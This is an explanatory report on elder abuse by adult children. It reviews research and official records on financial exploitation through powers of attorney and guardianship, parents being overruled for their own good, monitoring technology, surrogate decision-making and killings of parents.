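*Adverse childhood experiences and elder abuse victimization nexus* (Awuviry-Newton, Saunders and colleagues, 2025) and *Association between adverse childhood experiences and elder abuse victimization* (2025) each combined nine studies of abuse in old age and hardship in the victim's own childhood. Because they looked at the victim's childhood rather than the abuser's, these reviews don't test repayment. The later review found that older people who had suffered such hardship, which can include beatings, neglect or a parent's addiction, had 1.86 times the odds of abuse in old age. For those with several kinds of hardship, the odds were 2.45 times as high.

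These results suggest that a woman whose father beat her in the 1950s is more likely than other women to suffer abuse at 75. They don't show whether she ever hit her son, or whether a son she had hit would be more likely to hit her. To test whether children repay their parents' mistreatment, researchers would have to ask a random sample of adult children how their parents treated them, then compare the answers of those who mistreat a parent with the answers of those who don't.

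### Abusers with less money and standing than the parent

The Boston comparison is evidence against the idea that having power over a parent is enough to cause abuse. Victims depended on their abusers about as much as other older people depended on their relatives, so a difference in the relatives' control over them is unlikely to explain the abuse. The abusers had more problems than the other relatives and depended more on the older person.

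In many cases the abuser has less money or standing than the parent. A jobless man of 45 who lives in his mother's house, for example, has no financial power over her. In *Elder Abuse: Its Relationship to Other Forms of Domestic Violence* (1985), Finkelhor and Pillemer suggested that abuse of an older person may be the abuser's reaction against being dependent. On this view, a son might hit his mother partly because he resents having to ask her for money.

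He is still likely to be physically stronger, and her advantages may be hard to use. The law may let her tell him to leave, but parents interviewed in the studies that Klun and colleagues review often kept quiet out of love, shame or fear of what would happen to the child. Jackson and Hafemeister likewise found that victims of physical abuse often wanted to protect the abuser. Owning the house gives a mother little power over her son if she could not bear to see him homeless.

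Control over a parent's body or money makes some kinds of harm easier, especially neglect and theft. But many children with this control don't abuse it, and some of the most violent have little control over anything except the parent they live with. None of these studies compared children who had similar problems but different degrees of control over a parent, so they did not measure the separate effect of control.

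## Court, bank and agency records: money taken from parents

Theft often leaves records that shouting and neglect do not. Bank statements, property deeds and court files can show what an adult child took from a parent who never noticed the loss or has forgotten it. But officials usually examine these records only after someone becomes suspicious, and many transfers look legitimate because the child had legal authority to make them. That authority usually comes from a power of attorney, which the parent grants, or from guardianship, which a court imposes.

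### How a power of attorney works

In England and Wales, a parent makes a lasting power of attorney (LPA) in four steps:

1. While still able to understand the document, the parent names one or more attorneys, who don't have to be lawyers, and signs in front of a witness.
2. A "certificate provider" signs to confirm that the parent understands the document and that nobody is pressuring them. This can be a professional, such as a doctor or solicitor, or a friend of at least two years.
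3. The attorneys sign to accept their duties.
4. The parent or an attorney sends the document to the Office of the Public Guardian, the government body that keeps the register.

A lasting power of attorney (LPA) covers either money and property or health and care. Registering each type costs £92, according to Do It Legally's *LPA Fees 2026* (2026). After registration, attorneys can use the money LPA immediately if the parent agrees, but they can use the health LPA only for decisions the parent can no longer make.

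The Mental Capacity Act 2005 and its code of practice require attorneys to act in the parent's best interests, keep the parent's money separate from their own, keep accounts and not profit from the role. But nobody routinely asks to see the accounts, and the Public Guardian examines them only after someone raises a concern.

The certificate provider is therefore one of the few safeguards, but not always a strong one. Heald and O'Connell, writing for the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, quote its former president, who complained that a 2023 reform did not spell out the provider's responsibility to confirm mental capacity. *Fraudster turned will writer "should not have certified LPAs"* (Rose, 2026) describes a case in which a court canceled six LPAs because the certificate provider was a convicted fraudster.

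State law governs American powers of attorney, and officials usually scrutinize them even less. The parent typically signs before a notary, who checks the parent's identity. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that most states have adopted, the document takes effect when signed unless it says otherwise, and it stays in force if the parent loses capacity. Most states have no general register of these documents. The child, whom American law calls the agent, must keep records but usually has to show them only if the parent, a court or an agency such as adult protective services asks. A sibling can ask a court to step in, but has to learn that something is wrong and pay a lawyer.

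This light supervision keeps the arrangement cheap and private, which suits a parent whose child is honest. But it leaves much of the checking to the parent, who may no longer be able to read a bank statement.

### How guardianship works

Guardianship usually begins when a parent can no longer make decisions and has no suitable power of attorney. A relative, hospital or public agency applies to a court. The judge considers medical evidence about the parent's abilities and may appoint a relative, a professional or an agency as guardian. The parent then typically loses basic rights, including the right to sign contracts, vote, marry, sell a house or decide on medical treatment, according to *Guardianships* (2010), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress.

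A guardian who manages money usually has to list the parent's property, buy a bond that covers losses from misconduct, and file accounts every year. English courts instead appoint a "deputy", who sends the Public Guardian an annual report and pays for supervision out of the parent's funds.

| | Power of attorney | Guardianship or deputyship |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the child | The parent | A judge |
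| When it begins | While the parent can still understand it | After a court finds that the parent cannot decide |
| Effect on the parent's rights | The parent can still decide while able to | The parent loses some or all rights to decide |
| Accounts | On request | Usually every year |
| Who checks them | Usually nobody, unless someone complains | A court or public office |

Scale helps explain why deputies are supervised more closely than attorneys. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records 10,620,245 registered powers of attorney and 64,456 deputyships, or about 165 powers for every deputyship. Even for the smaller group, the office took an average of 22 working days to review a deputy's annual report, against a target of 15.

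### Accounts that nobody files

American courts often fail to enforce the rules for guardians. The Texas Courts' *Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* describes a review of 7,590 guardianship files. Auditors recommended closing 2,921 and classified the other 4,669 as active. About 34% of the active cases did not meet the reporting rules, and 40% lacked annual accounts. These percentages appear to be shares of different totals, presumably because only guardians who manage money owe accounts. The auditors also discovered that 474 people under guardianship had died.

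Most of these files came from 22 counties that the program chose because they had done badly in earlier audits, so Texas as a whole probably does better. But in the two counties with first-time audits, 43% of cases lacked annual accounts. Most Texas counties also have no court staff dedicated to monitoring guardians.

Missing paperwork does not prove theft. Among 708 active cases in the two first-time counties, auditors raised nine concerns about people's well-being and none about fraud. However, auditors are unlikely to find fraud in accounts that a guardian never filed.

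GAO's 2010 investigation reviewed 20 closed cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 victims. Courts had failed to oversee the guardian in 12 of the cases. GAO looked for cases that involved professionals, several victims or large losses, so the results are weak evidence about sons and daughters. It also collected allegations, including one that a grandson in Florida became his 93-year-old grandmother's temporary guardian by claiming that she had terminal cancer. He moved her to a hospice, where she died 12 days later from the effects of morphine. She turned out to have a treatable bowel disease, and the grandson was also accused of stealing $250,000 from her estate.

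Nobody knows what share of American guardians steal. In *Guardianships* (2004), GAO found that few courts could provide a basis for estimating how many older people had guardians. In *Elder Abuse* (2016), GAO still could not establish the number of guardians, older people under guardianship or abuse cases. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Recommendation Updates* shows that the state's courts were still working on the reliability of their guardianship data after a 2025 audit. AARP's *Adult Guardianship* states that most guardians do their job properly. That is plausible, but nobody can calculate the percentage without a count of guardians.

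### How the money leaves

Many children who steal from a parent need no legal authority to do it. In *Elder Financial Exploitation*, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) analyzed reports from banks and other financial firms. It found that trusted people who stole from older adults mostly used simple methods. They transferred money online, forged a signature on a check, used the parent's card, or paid their own bills from the parent's account. Some took the parent to the bank and had them withdraw cash. Most made little effort to hide the payments. Children who stole tended to live near the parent, even when they took the money electronically.

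The house is often the largest single loss. A parent may sign it over in return for a promise of care, or a child with a power of attorney may sell it and keep the proceeds. A parent may also add a child to the deed, and under some forms of joint ownership the surviving owner gets the whole house, whatever the will says.

Wills are harder for a child to change directly, because someone with power of attorney generally can't make one for the parent. But a child can choose the lawyer, drive the parent to the appointment and tell the lawyer what the parent supposedly wants. A change can also be unsound even if the family is honest. Hilborne (2026), in *Elderly client "did not understand" change solicitor made to will*, reports that a judge criticized a solicitor who had not made sure that a man with Parkinson's disease understood a change to his instructions. Disputes over wills usually reach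 court after the parent, who could best explain what they wanted, has died.

An unpaid care bill can be the first sign that a child is taking money, but it can also have an innocent explanation. The Public Guardian's report describes a case of each kind. In one, attorneys made large gifts from a person's money, refused to provide accounts and left the person in debt. They also neglected the person's care, which led to serious injuries. A court canceled both lasting powers of attorney and appointed a professional deputy. In the other, a care home threatened to evict someone over unpaid fees. The attorneys had taken nothing, but they were overwhelmed by having to decide whether to sell the person's house. They agreed to defer the fees against its value, and the investigation closed.

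### Gifts, wages and early inheritance

Other payments are hard to classify because the same transfer can be generous, fair or dishonest, depending on what the parent wanted and understood. English law lets someone with power of attorney make reasonable gifts on occasions such as birthdays and weddings, but larger gifts need a court's approval. The American model law allows gifts only if the power of attorney explicitly authorizes them, and limits them to the annual gift tax exemption ($19,000 per recipient in 2026) unless the document sets a different limit. A son who stays within these limits can still give himself something his mother would have refused.

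Paying a child for care raises a similar problem. Suppose a daughter looks after her father for 30 hours a week, or 130 hours a month, and pays herself $2,000 a month from his account. That is $15.38 an hour, well below the $20.41 at which AARP values family care. The arrangement is a bargain for him if he agreed to it while he was able to and she works the hours. But it may look like theft if she set the wage herself and her brother finds out from a bank statement. A written agreement, made while the father still understands it, protects both of them.

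Parents owe their children no inheritance while alive, and there may be nothing left to inherit, though children who take money early may feel that they are only collecting what will be theirs. Suppose a widow has $300,000 and her nursing home costs $8,000 a month. Her money would last about 37 months. If her son transfers "his half" to himself when she moves in, the rest will last less than 19. If she lives for four years, her care would have used up the whole estate, so he has taken $150,000 that he would never have inherited.

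The transfer can also cost her public help. Medicaid, the American program that pays for nursing homes when people run out of money, generally checks for gifts in the previous five years. It then refuses to pay for a period equal to the gift divided by the average monthly cost of care. In this example that is

$150,000 ÷ $8,000 = 18.75 months

The mother could therefore need care that neither she nor Medicaid can pay for, unless her son returns the money or she qualifies for an exception. However, a parent can give the house without penalty to a child who lived there for at least two years before the parent moved to a nursing home and whose care delayed that move.

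### What American banks report

FinCEN's analysis covers 155,415 reports filed between June 2022 and June 2023. They described about $27 billion in suspicious activity, but that total includes failed attempts and some double counting. About 80% of the reports concerned scams by strangers, and about 20% concerned theft by someone the older person trusted. Adult children were the suspects in nearly 40% of the theft cases. Children therefore account for roughly

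155,415 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 12,400 reports

or 8% of the total. With about 80 million Americans aged 60 and over, that is around 1.6 reports a year for every 10,000 older people.

The children's share comes from a manual review that was probably small. The average theft report involved $98,863, but two reports, one of more than $3 million and one of more than $2 million, raised that figure. Removing them lowers the average to $70,695, which is possible only if the average was based on roughly 170 to 240 theft reports. If the children's share comes from the same sample, its margin of error is about seven percentage points. The median theft, $23,762, is a better guide to a typical case.

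Adult protective services attributed a larger share to children, about 60% of the financial abuse they confirmed in 1996. Banks may recognize a theft by a hired carer more easily than one by a daughter who has permission to use the account. They also don't have to report transactions that total less than $5,000 ($2,000 for some other firms), so a son who takes $100 a week may not be reported for a long time. But banks are reporting suspicions, and some of the suspected children will have been paying the parent's bills.

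The growth in reports is a poor measure of the growth in theft. *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation*, by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), counted just over 180,000 suspicious activities between 2013 and 2017, not many more than the number of reports filed in the single year from mid-2022. FinCEN had asked firms to look for exploitation and label it in their reports, which probably explains part of the increase. Theft made up 38% of reports in an earlier FinCEN analysis, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Its share could have fallen to 20% simply because reports of scams grew faster.

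### A rate of detected suspicion in England and Wales

The Public Guardian's figures allow a rough calculation of how often officials investigate the people who hold these powers. In the year to March 2026, the office received 13,183 concerns and accepted 3,645 of them for investigation:

3,645 ÷ 10,620,245 = 0.034%, or about 1 investigation for every 2,900 registered powers

This slightly overstates the rate for attorneys, because the investigations also cover deputies. The figures don't separate children from spouses, friends and professionals.

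The true rate of wrongdoing is almost certainly higher. Many registered powers are not in use, because the people who made them still manage their own affairs. Many people also register two. Suppose that everyone has two powers and that one person in five has an attorney who is actually handling their affairs. The number of people at risk is then

10,620,245 ÷ 2 ÷ 5 = 1.06 million

and the rate rises tenfold, to about 1 in 290. That is still far below the 2% or more of older people who report financial abuse in surveys, though surveys include theft by people with no legal authority.

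Some cases never reach an investigator. A parent with dementia may not notice the loss, and an only child has no sibling who might complain. The office can generally investigate only when the parent lacks mental capacity, and its oversight ends when the parent dies. Investigations took 198 working days on average, about nine months, so some parents will have died before theirs finished.

The number of investigations also depends on the office's own decisions. Concerns rose by 17% over the year, but new investigations fell by 5%, partly because the office screened complaints more strictly. Professional Adviser's *Advisers urged to remain 'alert' as LPA financial misconduct complaints rise* (2026) reports that complaints of financial misconduct under lasting powers of attorney (LPAs) reached a record of almost 12,000. The rise could reflect more theft, more LPAs in use or more people who know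 where to complain.

Of the 2,982 investigations that closed during the year, 13% (about 390) led to court action, or roughly 1 for every 27,000 registered powers of attorney. Another 5% ended with a milder measure, such as a demand for new accounts in a few months. The other 82% needed no further action. Some of these were probably false alarms, such as a complaint from a brother who resents his sister's control of the money. But the 82% also includes cases where the investigation itself resolved a problem, so it should not be read as the share of attorneys who did nothing wrong.

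### Reforms and whether they work

The best evidence concerns American laws that let financial professionals intervene. In 2016 an association of state securities regulators published a model law that requires these professionals to report suspected exploitation to the authorities. It also allows them to call a contact the customer has named and to delay a suspicious payment. By 2020, 30 states had adopted a version, according to Rice Business.

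States adopted the law at different times, so researchers could compare places that already had it with places that did not. *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020) found that the law reduced suspected cases by 4% to 6% and personal bankruptcies by 4.5%. A later version of the study, *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (2022), also found a fall in financial crimes against older people in FBI data. This makes it more likely that abuse really fell, rather than that firms reported fewer cases once they could block payments themselves. The effect was stronger for high-value crimes and where older people were more isolated.

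These estimates cover exploitation by anyone, so the effect on theft by children could be smaller. A bank clerk may question a $50,000 transfer to a stranger but not a daughter's regular cash withdrawals. Payment holds can also delay an honest child trying to pay a care home. Rininger (2023) notes that extending permissive rules to banks and credit unions would still not oblige them to stop a theft. American Banker's *States are holding banks more accountable for elder fraud* describes state laws that go further by requiring banks to report suspected fraud or hold payments.

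Audits appear to improve the supervision of guardians, at least as measured by compliance scores. When Texas auditors returned to the counties with the worst records, those scores had risen by 11% on average. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, because places chosen for unusually bad results tend to score better the next time. Even after the improvement, 35% of active cases in those counties broke the reporting rules. The scores measure whether guardians file reports, and a dishonest guardian can file a false one.

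The government plans to tighten the registration of lasting powers of attorney (LPAs) in England and Wales. Anthony Collins' *Latest updates on Lasting Powers of Attorney* (2025) describes an online system that would check the identity of parents, attorneys and certificate providers. The main changes under the *Powers of Attorney Act 2023* begin only when the government makes further regulations, and in July 2026 the Public Guardian was still preparing for live tests. Identity checks should make it harder for a son to forge an LPA in his mother's name, but they will not stop a son she did appoint from taking her money years later.

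Under supported decision-making, the parent keeps the power to decide but chooses someone to explain a bill or contract. Legislation introduced in the US Senate in March 2026 would make this the default alternative to guardianship, according to congress.wiki's *Guardianship Bill of Rights Act of 2026* (2026), but it had not advanced beyond its introduction. British banks are also trying to help customers keep control. Their trade body, UK Finance, announced measures in November 2026 for people with limited or fluctuating capacity, according to Bolwig's *Mental capacity and financial independence* (2026).

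There seems to be no good evidence yet on whether supported decision-making reduces theft. A parent who still sees the bank statements has a better chance of noticing a missing $500, but a helper who explains every document can also mislead the parent. The approach offers little to a parent with advanced dementia, who cannot make financial decisions even with help.

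## Interviews and paired studies: overruling a parent for the parent's good

Benevolent paternalism means overruling a parent who can still make decisions, because the child believes it is for the parent's good. A child can do this while treating the parent gently and never touching the parent's money. Few people would report it as abuse, and the child may be proud of it, so researchers study it mainly by interviewing parents and children, ideally separately.

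Suppose that a widower of 82 wants to go on driving although his sight is failing. His daughter can try to stop him in four ways:

- Persuading: she talks to him about his eye test and a recent near miss, and accepts his answer.
- Pressing: she says she will stop bringing the grandchildren unless he gives up the car.
- Deceiving: she disconnects the battery and tells him the car has broken down.
- Overruling: she takes the keys and sells the car.

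A daughter who persuades her father leaves the choice with him. If she presses him, he can still refuse, but she has attached a consequence to refusing. Deceiving him can be worse for him than openly overruling him, because he can't object to a decision he doesn't know she has made.

If he had severe dementia and could not grasp the danger, someone would have to decide for him, and that would not be benevolent paternalism in this sense. Driving is also a mixed case, because stopping him protects other people. Moving a mother out of her own house against her will is a clearer example, because by staying she mostly risks only herself.

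### How far children go

Toyokawa, Darling and Toyokawa (2021), in *Monitoring, Scaffolding, Intervening, and Overriding*, held group discussions with 16 adult children in the San Diego area. All agreed that, in principle, their parents' decisions were their parents' to make. Most watched and argued for a long time before they overruled a parent. They usually did so only after something had gone wrong, or when an authority such as a doctor or minister told them to.

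One woman monitored the driving of her father, who had poor sight in one eye. He had told her that nobody else could take her mother to the doctor. Another woman hid her father's keys and sold his car after his doctor said he could no longer drive. A third woman's mother had severe sight problems and lived alone in Alabama, in a house with serious hygiene problems. The mother's minister said she could not keep living there, but she refused to leave. Her daughter invited her to California for a visit and never let her go back. The move may well have protected the mother's health, but she had no chance to contest it before she left home.

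Parents sometimes protected their independence by keeping things from their children. One mother sold her house to move in with a daughter and son-in-law without telling her other daughter, who would have objected. The plan failed, and the mother ended up alone in a mobile home. A child who interferes too readily may not hear about a bad plan in time to argue against it.

These 16 people were recruited through churches, volunteer groups and friends, and they described their own conduct in front of others. They may have overruled their parents more often than they said.

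A larger survey also suggests that children often give way. In *Adult Children's Responses to Parent "Stubbornness"* (2017), the most common response among 383 middle-aged adults was to let the matter go. Those who more often let things go had more symptoms of depression, while those on better terms with their parents did so less and reasoned more, so letting go isn't always a sign of respect.

Adult children may gain influence over their parents once they provide regular care. *Older adults influence in family care* (2016) covered ten pairs, each made up of an older parent and the daughter who cared for them. When they disagreed, the daughters mostly reasoned with their parents, while the parents walked away or dropped their request. The daughters also said they made health and safety decisions for their parents.

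### What parents say when asked separately

For *Mothers' and Daughters' Paternalism Beliefs and Caregiving Decision Making*, Cicirelli (2003) interviewed 50 mothers and their daughters individually. The mothers were 83 on average and mentally able, and each daughter gave at least ten hours of help a week. Daughters made more paternalistic decisions when the mother was more dependent and when either woman believed more strongly in paternalism.

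The mother's beliefs matter because a mother who thinks it right for her daughter to decide may be handing over the choice willingly. Among 36 pairs in which the mother did not yet need care, 64% of the mothers believed strongly in paternalism, compared with 36% of the daughters. But it is easier for a parent to accept the idea before a child has acted on it. In Cicirelli's pairs, mothers reported more conflict when their daughters believed more strongly in paternalism, whatever the mothers themselves believed.

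Children can also mistake physical weakness for poor judgment. Even among mothers whose minds are sound, those who need more help with personal care have less confidence in their own decisions, and their daughters have less confidence in those decisions too.

Many disagreements go unspoken. In *Caregiving decision making by older mothers and adult children* (2006), 59 pairs discussed a hypothetical case. They usually raised few alternatives, settled quickly on one and justified it afterward. A mother who would have preferred another option may never have heard it mentioned.

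Parents and children also describe the same behavior differently. *My Parent is so Stubborn!*, by Allison Heid, Steven Zarit and Karen Fingerman, used data from 189 parent-child pairs. Over 77% of the children said their parent at least sometimes acted in ways people call stubborn, and 66% of the parents said so of themselves. Children reported more of this behavior in parents with disabilities, whereas parents linked it to their own personalities. According to Penn State's *Communication is key when dealing with aging parents*, these children were not providing heavy care, so the figures may not apply to dependent parents.

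The label favors the child's view. One survey item, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS, was whether parents ignored advice that would make their lives easier or safer. A parent would score the same for ignoring bad advice as for ignoring good advice. Much of what children call stubbornness may put nobody in danger. In *Relationship tensions and mood* (Heid, Kim and colleagues, 2018), 192 middle-aged adults kept a diary for a week, and 31% recorded a parent being insistent, but only 17% recorded risky behavior.

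### Cameras, sensors and trackers

A child can restrict a parent without forbidding anything, for example by monitoring them. Berridge and Wetle (2019), in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, privately interviewed ten American mothers and one adult child of each. The mothers lived alone and received meals from a charity. Most of the women recruited for the study were poor enough to qualify for Medicaid, and all had several chronic illnesses. The interviewer described three devices and asked each person whether they would consider using them for the mother, now or in the future.

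| Device | Mothers open to it | Children open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracker | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors in the home | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web camera running all day | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whenever a pair disagreed, the child was in favor and the mother against, so the table implies that six of the ten pairs disagreed about the camera. If mothers and children were equally likely to be the one in favor, all six disagreements would go the same way only 1 time in 32. The direction is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the sample is far too small to show how common such disagreements are.

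All ten children also doubted that their mother would understand the devices, but every mother correctly explained all three in her own words. Seven children did not think their mother needed to understand the devices fully, and nine were confident they could talk her into accepting them. The three children who were already considering a camera said it would not affect their mother's privacy at all, but their mothers strongly opposed cameras, mainly because of privacy.

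One mother worried about being seen taking forbidden food from the refrigerator. Most worried that monitoring could expose a romance, and one of them told the interviewer that she was in love. A child who thinks privacy only means not being filmed in the bathroom would miss both concerns.

None of these mothers had lived with the devices, and some might have come to like them. Several saw that a tracker could help them go out with more confidence. But older people in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* feared that if their children knew too much, the children would start a conversation about the parent leaving home. These older people wanted to be able to switch the system off.

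Not all children put safety first. Many of the only children in *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* thought a parent's wishes should come before other considerations. Some children who install cameras are uneasy about it. One son in *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care* had put a camera in the room of his mother, who had mild cognitive impairment, and felt uncomfortable when it showed her changing her clothes.

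### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

When a patient can't decide, doctors often turn to a surrogate, who is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made. Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether the surrogate chose correctly, so they test surrogates with hypothetical cases. For example, a patient who can still decide might say whether they would want a breathing machine if a stroke left them in a coma. The surrogate then predicts the answer without hearing it.

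Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) combined 16 studies of this kind. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the studies covered 2,595 pairs, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers, and over 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates were right 68% of the time (confidence interval 63% to 72%), and that they did better when the scenario involved the patient's current health (79%) than when it involved dementia (58%). If the answers are simply yes or no, random guessing would be right half the time.

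These surrogates included spouses as well as children. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a similar median of 71%, but results ranged from 33% to 100%.

Even a high percentage can reflect little knowledge of the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who knew nothing about the patient and always answered yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

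kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement corrected for chance was (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For one of the other scenarios, it was slightly below zero.

The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement from single, informal conversations. In one of the studies in the dementia review, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate, though families who discuss such things may already know each other better. In another, surrogates were more accurate if they had listened to the patient discuss their values with a member of the research team. *I Wish I Knew*, which concerns partners rather than children, suggests that earlier conversations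 may only make surrogates less likely to answer "don't know."

Most choices that children make for dependent parents are less dramatic than whether to use a breathing machine. In *Adult children as informants about parent's psychosocial preferences*, Carpenter, Lee and colleagues found that children in 80 parent-child pairs generally knew their parents' everyday preferences well but underestimated how much their parents still cared about learning and personal growth. A daughter who makes this mistake might see her father's car mainly as a way to get groceries and think a delivery service can replace it.

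### When help does harm

Doing too much for a parent can weaken abilities that the parent still has. Avorn and Langer tested this in *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (1982), a randomized trial with 72 residents. Staff helped some residents with a simple jigsaw puzzle and only encouraged others. The residents who were helped did worse afterward, while those who were encouraged improved. The same thing could happen to a mother whose son always buttons her coat because it is quicker, although a puzzle is very different from daily tasks like washing or cooking.

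A parent who loses the car may also become depressed. *Driving Cessation and Health Outcomes in Older Adults* (Chihuri and colleagues, 2016) combined earlier studies and found that older adults who stopped driving had nearly twice the odds of depressive symptoms. Failing health often makes people stop driving and can also cause depression, so giving up the car may not account for the whole difference.

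On the other hand, an accident can cost a parent more freedom than a restriction would have. Suppose that a mother has five years to live and values a year in her own home at 1, a year in her daughter's home at 0.7 and a year in a nursing home at 0.3. Moving in with her daughter is worth 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. Staying is worth 5 if all goes well, but only 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 if a fall puts her in a nursing home after a year. If p is the chance of that fall, and moving would prevent it, the two choices are equal when

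5 × (1 − p) + 2.2 × p = 3.5, so p = 54%

Moving would therefore give her more of what she values only if the chance of a fall were above 50%. If she valued life with her daughter at 0.9, the threshold would drop to 18%. The daughter may be the better judge of the risk of a fall, but the mother knows better how she would feel about leaving home.

Some restrictions limit a parent so little that even a small risk can justify them. A rule that a daughter must approve her mother's transfers above $5,000 hardly changes the mother's week, and could protect the money that pays for her help at home. Other measures reduce risk without restricting the parent. One mother in the San Diego study refused help in the bathroom, so her daughter put in grab rails and non-slip mats.

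### The parent's right and the child's claim

The main argument against overruling a capable parent is that people are entitled to take risks with their own lives. They bear the consequences and usually know best what they would give up for safety. KFF Health News quotes Anne Sansevero, who chairs the board of an association of care managers, on parents whose minds are intact: "They have a right to make choices for themselves."

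The law is largely consistent with this view. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions unless someone shows otherwise, and an unwise decision is not enough to show it. A person has capacity if they can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to use it, weigh it and communicate a choice. The widower may pass this test and still lose his license, because his driving could endanger others. However, the presumption is hard to rely on within a family. If his daughter sells the car without his consent, he would have to take action against her while depending on her to drive him to the shops.

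This argument is weaker when much of the burden would fall on the child. If a mother falls at home, her daughter may have to give up her job to nurse her. The daughter can fairly decide how much help to give, and may refuse, for example, to drive across the city every night to check the stove. Her mother can then still stay at home and find other help, which she could not do if her daughter sold the house. But if the mother has nobody else, the refusal may force her out as surely as a sale would.

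Monitoring raises the same conflict of interest. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* points out that the risks and benefits of monitoring differ for parents and children. A camera that shows a mother safely in bed lets her daughter sleep, while the mother gives up her privacy. The daughter's wish to sleep is reasonable, but it is a reason to ask her mother for a favor, and she may be tempted to say the camera is for her mother's own good.

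### What affection does and does not guarantee

Affection is probably one reason so many children hesitate to overrule a parent, but it can also lead them to do it. A daughter who cared less about her father might let him keep driving. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on their preferences. Some of the wrong predictions in the hypothetical cases may therefore come from surrogates who chose what they thought best for the patient.

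Better information would not fully solve this problem. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews about computer programs that would estimate what a patient wanted. All 26 people interviewed had made decisions for a patient, and 21 of them supported the idea. The other five said they would not use such a program because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. A major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made.

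## Death records and assisted-dying registers

A child who acts as a parent's surrogate can lawfully refuse treatment that would keep the parent alive. Children may also play a part in a parent's homicide or assisted death, both of which leave official records. After a homicide, the police try to identify a suspect. In an assisted death, a doctor or nurse lawfully helps a patient who has asked to die, then reports the patient's reasons to a public register.

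### Killings of parents

Police in England and Wales recorded 522 homicides in the year to March 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics. In 24 of them, the suspect was the adult victim's parent, son or daughter. That figure includes grown children killed by a parent, so at most 24 victims, or 4.6% of the total, are known to have been parents killed by a son or daughter.

About 11 million people in England and Wales are 65 or over. If nine in ten have a living child, there are about 10 million older parents, and the yearly rate is at most

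24 ÷ 10 million = 2.4 per million

Even that is probably too high, because some of the victims were under 65. By comparison, if 2.8% of older people are mistreated by an adult child each year, that is 28,000 per million, more than 10,000 times as many.

The American rate has been higher. In *Why Kids Kill Parents* (1992), the criminologist Kathleen Heide reported that children killed more than 300 parents a year in the United States between 1977 and 1986. That was about 1.5% of homicides, and roughly 11 per million Americans over 65. But many of those parents were middle-aged, and some of the killers were teenagers.

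Briefly's *Sons were suspects in almost one in five killings of UK women* summarizes figures from the Femicide Census, a project that records women killed by men in the UK. In one recent year, sons were suspected of killing their mothers in 19 cases. This was the highest number in the project's 16 years of data, so it isn't typical. The *Guardian* reported in 2025 that the project had counted more than 170 such cases over 15 years, or about 11 a year.

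### Psychosis, shared homes and earlier violence

In *Parricide* (2007), Dominique Bourget and colleagues examined coroners' files on 64 parents killed by their children in Quebec between 1990 and 2005. Of the 56 killers, 52 were sons. Psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, seemed to be involved in about two-thirds of the cases. An older study, Green's *Matricide by Sons* (1981), found schizophrenia in about three-quarters of 58 men who had killed their mothers. All were patients at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital that would not have admitted a mentally well son who killed for money. The Quebec figure is a better guide because the study didn't select cases by where the killer was sent.

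Very few people with psychosis kill a parent. English surveys suggest that about 0.7% of adults have a psychotic disorder, which would be about 340,000 people in England and Wales. If they committed two-thirds of the 24 killings, the yearly risk would be

16 ÷ 340,000 = about 1 in 21,000

Case series often describe an unmarried son who lived with the parent he killed. Many adults with severe mental illness live with their parents, so this pattern doesn't show that living together is dangerous in itself. Clarrie O'Callaghan, a co-founder of the Femicide Census, blames the killings of mothers on the collapse of mental health care, drug and alcohol problems, and insecure housing. According to Briefly, the sons had often abused earlier partners. A man whose partner leaves him because of his violence may have nowhere to go but his mother's house.

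### Deaths that homicide figures miss

Homicide figures include only deaths that someone recognized as crimes. The English figures for the year to March 2003 include 173 victims of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who had killed patients, most of them older women, over more than two decades. He certified many of the deaths as natural, and for years few people questioned them. A son who smothers his frail mother may also escape suspicion, because few people are surprised when a woman of 88 with heart disease dies in bed.

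Deaths from neglect are even harder to count. A bedridden father may die of an infection that began in an untreated bedsore, and the death certificate may list only the infection. Even if a doctor suspects neglect, prosecutors have to show that the child was responsible for the father's care, that the neglect was serious enough to be criminal, and that the father would not have died anyway.

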